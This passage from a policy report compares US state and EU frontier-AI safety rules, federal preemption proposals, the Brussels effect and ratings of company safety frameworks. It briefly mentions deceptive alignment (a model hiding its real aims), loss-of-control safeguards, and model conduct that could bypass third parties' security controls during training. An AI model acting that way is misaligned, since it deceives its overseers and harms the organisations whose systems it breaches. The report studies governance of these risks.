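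This explanation is plausible, but CSIS shows only that the participants overlapped and does not trace any particular clause to a particular person. Some agreement was also likely because CSIS chose policies that deal with the same problem, including a company's own proposal for such laws. Evidence of direct copying is stronger among the states, since New York and Illinois use California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

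CSIS calls the shared measures the "minimum common denominator" that the participants would accept. It also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once California had passed a text that industry could accept, the New York and Massachusetts bills moved towards it. New York's rewrite fits this account well, but Illinois fits it less well because its legislature started from the same text and made it stricter. CSIS also misstates the Illinois incident deadline, which makes the later laws look closer to California's than they are.

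### A rising floor or the least that industry would accept

On the optimistic reading, California set a minimum standard and later laws are raising it. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* describes the accountability in the Illinois law as "real, if modest" and recommends that other states go further by setting standards for an adequate framework.

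California may be the next state to raise the minimum requirements. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported in December that lawmakers there want to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. California has no audit requirement now, but if the bill passed, it would have one that is in some ways tougher than Illinois's.

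On the pessimistic reading, the common text requires only what the largest developers were already doing. The legislators' words support this. Wiener's office wrote in a California State Senate press release that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The legislative findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* state that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. By this account, the law was meant to bring the remaining developers up to that level.

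Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says SB 53 would let a company write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The company could also drop a promise by publishing a new framework. If it found a serious danger in a model already on the market, the law would not require it to reduce that danger. The group points out that Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough".

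The lack of a deployment ban matters most in cases like that of Anthropic's Mythos model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of the model because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have chosen differently.

Lawmakers could be converging on either a strict or a weak text, depending mainly on which bill is the starting point. The state laws are weaker than SB 1047 but stricter than SB 53. The history also suggests that strict provisions have become law only once the largest developers were willing to accept them. Audit requirements failed in California and New York in 2025, when companies opposed them, and passed in Illinois in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the bill. This does not prove that the companies had a veto, since the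 Illinois bill passed 110 to 0 and might have passed without their support.

OpenAI is clearly willing to accept more state regulation than it once was. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). By July 2026 it was praising what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they form a national standard. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed three core elements for such laws: a public framework with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits.

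Lehane's list would raise the requirements in California and New York, neither of which requires audits. But he also warned states against "policy creep" beyond the core elements. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* is more sceptical and describes the campaign as an effort to make state rules as favourable to the company as possible. A standard that OpenAI helped to write could therefore be stricter than California's law but hard to tighten later.

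A legislature's vote on a measure that the large developers oppose will be a better test of whether lawmakers are converging on a strict or a weak text. The deployment ban is the obvious candidate, because it would let a state overrule a company's judgement about its model.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter SB 53

OpenAI went beyond its own list on 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In a LinkedIn post, it asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It described such an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

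The proposal closely matches what went wrong in July, and a monitoring duty might have led OpenAI to discover the break-in sooner. However, the passage Engadget quotes contains no request for a wider list of reportable incidents. If legislators added only the monitoring duty, a developer could detect a break-in that injured nobody and still argue that it did not have to tell the state.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could protect OpenAI from competition. OpenAI had already paid for stronger security, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the law would make its rivals pay for it too. Kimura worried most about small developers but thought the protections might be needed. The effect on small developers would depend on whether legislators limited the new duty to large frontier developers,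 as they did with the framework requirement.

The timing made the amendment unlikely to pass. OpenAI requested it in the last days of the legislative session, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and did not say whether it would carry out the proposed monitoring of its models if the amendment failed. The session ended on 31 August, and legislators do not appear to have adopted the change. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

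### Federal law as a floor or a ceiling

Congress could settle which reading is right. It could set a federal floor of minimum duties that states could add to, or a federal ceiling that would replace (preempt) the state laws and bar states from requiring more.

A federal ceiling can raise the standard in one state and lower it in another. Suppose Congress required every large developer to publish a framework, hire an auditor each year and report incidents within seven days. If this were a floor, developers in California would gain an audit duty and a shorter deadline, while New York and Illinois would keep their 72-hour deadlines. If it were a ceiling, the audit duty would still apply everywhere, but the deadline in New York and Illinois would lengthen to seven days, and no state could bring back the deployment ban.

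The Trump administration wants a ceiling on state AI regulation. Its December 2025 executive order pressures states rather than repealing their laws, because only Congress or the courts can displace those. The order created the task force that may sue states, and it threatens to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Government Technology reported that this puts their broadband funding at risk. States have continued to legislate despite the threat. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following May.

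In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national law that would override burdensome state AI laws, including future ones. Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it.

The most developed proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to CSIS, its section on frontier models has the same core duties as the state laws, and the act would block state laws on AI development for three years. The draft also requires audits, so on that point it would be stricter than current law in California and New York.

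The three-year limit makes the draft less final than the White House's approach, but the draft could still interrupt state regulation for a long time. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, the block would last until mid-2030. Illinois might not run its own audits in that period, and New York's new office might have to stop enforcing an act a few months after it took effect. A block confined to laws on AI development could leave older laws in place, such as the consumer protection law that California is using against OpenAI.

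The proposal was still a discussion draft in November 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce a bill in the next one. In July, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* described federal legislation as unlikely in the near term and concluded that the three states had in effect created a national compliance standard.

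A permanent ceiling would also be risky because Congress is slow to change its laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that states such as California pass hundreds of bills a year and can correct an outdated definition, whereas amending a federal statute can take years even when most people agree on the change. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models the law covers, what frameworks must contain and which incidents developers must report.

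## Whether developers apply the strictest rule everywhere

Even if the laws stay different, companies could end up with one standard by following the strictest rule in every market. Law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the strictest rule comes from the EU. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) gives the example of Dow Chemical, which announced that all its products would meet the EU's chemical rules, including those sold outside the EU.

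Bradford calls the Brussels effect de facto when companies change what they do worldwide, and de jure when other governments copy the EU's law. CSIS doubts that a de jure effect explains the state laws, but a de facto effect doesn't depend on legislators. The de facto effect looks partial so far. Some EU requirements on security and on which risks to track have appeared in a worldwide framework, but firm commitments to outside testing and published forecasts mostly have not.

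### The conditions for a Brussels effect

Bradford lists five conditions, and safety frameworks meet only some of them fully.

| Condition | Does it hold for safety frameworks? |
|---|---|
| The EU market is too large to give up | Yes, for developers with many European customers |
| The regulator has the expertise and the penalties to enforce its rules | Partly: fines can reach 3 per cent of turnover, but the unit that evaluates models started with 36 people |
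| The EU's rules are the strictest | Partly: the states are stricter on publication and internal use |
| Companies can't escape by moving | Yes for models sold in the EU, less so for models that stay inside the company |
| Companies can't easily behave differently in each market | Only for some parts of a framework |

A market's influence on a company depends on its share of the company's sales. Bradford notes that EU rules on recycling cars barely affected American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in the EU, but changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers built. A Chinese AI developer with few European customers could similarly ignore the EU Code.

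Bradford also considers cases where two regulators are each stricter on different points. A company that can't separate its markets may then follow a combination of rules stricter than either regulator requires. An example would be a single framework with the EU's safety margin and New York's level of published detail.

The last condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, decides most cases. Sometimes the obstacle to dividing conduct is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the two American companies could not merge in America alone, even though regulators there had already cleared the deal. The obstacle can also be technical, as when Google found it hard to isolate its European data, or economic, as when it is cheaper to make a chemical to a single recipe. By contrast, film distributors could easily sell DVDs with different content in different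 regions, and employers can pay different minimum wages in different countries.

A safety framework covers some conduct that applies to every market and some that can differ between them. A developer normally tests a model once for all markets, because a model that can help someone make a weapon in Lyon can do so in Chicago. Protecting the weights from theft also protects every market. Developers can easily vary their documents, what they publish and how they report incidents, and OpenAI already gives the AI Office a fuller text than it gives the public.

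A developer can also release a model in one place and not another. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who are not US citizens. To block only these people, a developer must be able to separate them from its other customers.

The theory therefore predicts that strict rules will spread most in testing and security, which are hardest for outsiders to observe, and least in public documents. So a company may follow an EU requirement outside Europe even if its framework omits it.

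### What researchers expected for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung made the most detailed forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), two years before the EU adopted the AI Act. They expected a de facto effect, in which companies follow parts of the Act outside the EU without being legally required to, especially among large American companies with "high-risk" systems such as medical devices. They thought requirements on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity were among the most likely to spread.

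Much of their argument depends on what they call early forking. If a rule affects a basic feature of a product, the company has to split development early and maintain two versions, so it will often sell the compliant version everywhere. Most framework duties don't require an early split, because a company can train one model and then vary its filters, release dates and paperwork by country. A rule about how to train the model would be harder to confine to Europe.

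Before the Act had rules for general-purpose models, Siegmann and Anderljung thought there might be a de facto effect for these models too, because developers would want products built on them to meet EU requirements by default. That reason is weaker for safety frameworks, which concern the developer's own conduct more than its customers' products.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, summarises the reasoning: companies would differ greatly in how well they could separate their European operations or push back against strict enforcement. Crum himself expects governments to learn from one another's experiments, with the EU as one influence among several. He points out that the AI Act is largely procedural and leaves much open.

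Crum's point applies strongly to the EU Code, under which companies propose their own risk tiers. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) likewise finds that the Code gives too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working risk management system. Even if every company applied the Code worldwide, they would not all meet the same standard.

Another concern is that the wrong rules might spread. According to Crum's summary, Almada and Radu argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024) that the Act relies on a template from product safety law that protects fundamental rights poorly. If other countries copied the Act, they would copy that weakness too.

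The broadest survey of companies so far provides little evidence about frontier developers. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of these, 13 per cent had a formal AI governance framework, 53 per cent of those with a framework cited the AI Act, and 47 per cent of those citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. That leaves about 96 non-EU companies, or 3 per cent of the sample. Many of them sell in the EU, where the Act binds them anyway, and a company can cite the Act without applying it in other markets.

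### When one document is cheaper

A simple model shows when a company would choose a single worldwide document. Its figures are invented, and it covers only the yearly cost of writing, approving and maintaining the text. It leaves out the cost of the tests, which the company pays for once whether it has one document or several.

A single document has to meet the strictest applicable standard on each topic. With separate documents, some topics are covered more than once, and staff have to keep the documents consistent.

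| Topic (thousands of dollars a year) | American document | European document | Single document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and tests | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Safeguards and security | 200 | 250 | 250 |
| Manipulation and other EU-only risks | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Internal use and incident response | 150 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 550 | 750 | 850 |

The two separate documents cost $1.3 million together. With $100,000 for coordination, the total is $1.4 million. The single document costs $850,000 plus the added legal exposure, since American states may be able to enforce promises that the company wrote only for the EU. The single document is therefore cheaper if:

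added legal exposure < duplicated work + coordination

The cost of duplicated work on each topic is the smaller of the two costs, which adds up to $450,000 (200 + 200 + 0 + 50, in thousands). The break-even point is therefore $550,000 a year.

Suppose breaking one of the EU-only promises would cost the company $5 million, made up of $3 million in first-violation penalties across the three states and $2 million in legal fees. If the yearly chance of this is 5 per cent, the expected cost is $250,000 and the single document is cheaper by $300,000. If the chance is 20 per cent, the expected cost is $1 million and separate documents are cheaper by $450,000. The two options cost the same at 11 per cent.

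A company that is confident of keeping its promises should therefore prefer one document. A company can also reduce the legal exposure from a single document by promising less and using vaguer wording. It would then have one worldwide text without applying the strictest rule.

Developers have less reason to apply the strictest rule everywhere when it delays a release. The EU Code normally requires outside evaluation before a model goes on the EU market, and treats 20 business days as enough for most tests. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a month, a quarter of it in the EU. Waiting a month everywhere instead of only in the EU would delay another $75 million of revenue, far more than the company could save on documents. The company would have a strong reason to release the model first in the United States, where people would be using it before the evaluators had finished.

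The model also assumes that one requirement is always stricter than the other, which isn't true of the requirements on publication and confidentiality. The states call for a public text with few redactions, while the EU Code calls for a complete text that the AI Office keeps confidential. A company could satisfy both with one text only by publishing everything, including its safeguards' weaknesses, so it needs two versions even if one would be cheaper.

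Incident reports involve a similar trade-off, because an earlier report usually contains less information. To meet both a short deadline and a demand for the root cause, a company has to report more than once.

### EU requirements in worldwide frameworks

The Commission published the EU Code on 10 July 2025. If the Code were changing practice worldwide, requirements found only in the Code should have started to appear in companies' global frameworks after that date, or shortly before it as drafts circulated.

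Google is the best test case because it has one framework for every market and has revised it both before and after that date. Google DeepMind lists version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

The summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* mentions misuse and deceptive alignment (a model hiding its real aims), but not manipulation. Version 3.0 added a threshold for harmful manipulation less than eleven weeks after the Code made it a mandatory risk. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) credited the update to work with experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from earlier versions, and "evolving best practices in frontier AI safety".

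The timing fits a Brussels effect but does not prove one. Google also had its own research programme on manipulation, so it might have added the threshold without the Code. Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments that randomly assigned participants to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or material that involved no AI. Researchers measured participants' attitudes before and after.

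The threshold is also weaker than the Code's text suggests. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind still calls it "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. The framework gives no test score for this, although the Code calls for measurable tiers.

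The security changes in version 3.1 provide stronger evidence. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the previous version recommended the second of RAND's security levels for models that cross a misuse threshold. The new one adds measures against insiders and well-resourced outside groups that do not work for a state. The Code requires companies to plan for both kinds of threat. The post notes that the industry was also taking insider threats more seriously at the time, so the Code may not be the only cause. Better security for the weights protects customers everywhere.

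Google's new review clause is even closer to the Code. Google promises to review its framework earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, has been "materially undermined". The Code's trigger for an early review is almost the same, and the state laws have no equivalent. This suggests that Google wrote parts of its worldwide text with the Code in mind, though extending a review clause to every market takes little effort.

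Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google involves external parties in evaluation "where required or appropriate". That wording lets Google use outside evaluators for the EU and decide for itself elsewhere. OpenAI's public framework gives OpenAI similar freedom.

xAI's framework moved away from the Code. Stelling and colleagues compared its February 2025 version with the one from August 2025, the month after the Code appeared. The earlier version committed xAI to having outsiders test its safeguards. The later one says only that xAI "may" give vetted outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, so it may still arrange outside tests for the AI Office. It has not promised them to the rest of the world in that text.

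The sections on risk management and thresholds in version 3.1 of Google's framework contain no forecast of when its models will reach the next risk tier, and OpenAI's public framework has no such forecast either. The theory predicts this, because a company can easily keep a forecast in its confidential European document.

The Code requires developers to search for new kinds of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found almost no promises to do so in twelve companies' frameworks, including the versions that Google and xAI published after the Code. Nine companies scored zero on this point and none scored above 10 per cent. In an early version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, but it later dropped that promise.

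A framework may match the Code because the Code was based on companies' existing practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a University of Oxford study, compared companies' documents with the Code's safety measures and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. The risk forecast and the search for unknown risks are therefore better tests of the Code's influence than, say, capability thresholds, which companies were already using in 2023.

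In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a research organisation that rates developers' risk management, predicted gradual change and a significant effect by mid-2026. Google's revisions are consistent with this prediction, but the lack of promises on outside tests suggests that the effect on public frameworks was still limited by then.

### Scores for framework quality

Ratings of frameworks cover more than a comparison of a few clauses. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, divided their 65 criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may". One researcher scored all twelve frameworks on the governance criteria and another scored them on the other criteria. Two others then checked all the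 scores for consistency.

OpenAI scored 33 per cent, just behind Anthropic, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8 per cent. The study also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision from any of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best provision |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
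| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could therefore triple the median score by copying one another. The gap is widest in governance, probably because banks and airlines already have risk officers and internal audits that AI developers could imitate. The highest score companies could reach this way for analysing risks is low, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet.

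Several weaknesses were common:

- Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.
- No company set a clear numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

Both companies that revised their frameworks during the study made them vaguer in places. When Google added its manipulation threshold in version 3.0, it also removed the names of the councils that review risk. It changed another threshold from doubling the pace of AI research to "substantially accelerating" it, and began allowing comparisons with competitors' models when judging whether a risk was acceptable. A company can therefore adopt one strict rule while loosening other parts of the same document.

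These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company can score well while breaking detailed promises, or badly because its framework is short, even if its internal practice is good. The study also gives credit for having a threshold, even one set too high. Rankings depend on what a rating counts. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google 20 in this study, but AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and Google 20 because it counted more than frameworks. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

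The scores are even weaker evidence of the effect of law. The researchers scored Anthropic's voluntary policy, not its SB 53 compliance framework, so they could not detect an improvement that Anthropic made only in the framework. Law could also lower scores, because companies that fear penalties might replace "we will" with "we may" while running the same tests.

In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute found fuller frameworks at Meta and xAI, which suggests some later change in practice. The timing suggests that law had an effect, but it is unclear which law, because EU enforcement and the New York deadline were both close.

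A better test would score the same companies before and after the Code, and compare topics that only the EU regulates with topics that no law covers. If scores rose by 20 points on the EU-only topics and by 15 on the unregulated ones, only about five points could plausibly be due to the Code. With about a dozen companies, even that difference might be chance.

Better documents also would not prove that companies had become safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of frameworks uncertain, partly because outsiders have rarely checked whether developers follow them. The EU's confidential Model Reports should contain some of the missing evidence, such as whether a company ran its manipulation tests before releasing a model in Europe. To find out whether the company had released the model elsewhere before running those tests, the AI Office would need to compare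 the test dates with the release dates in other markets.
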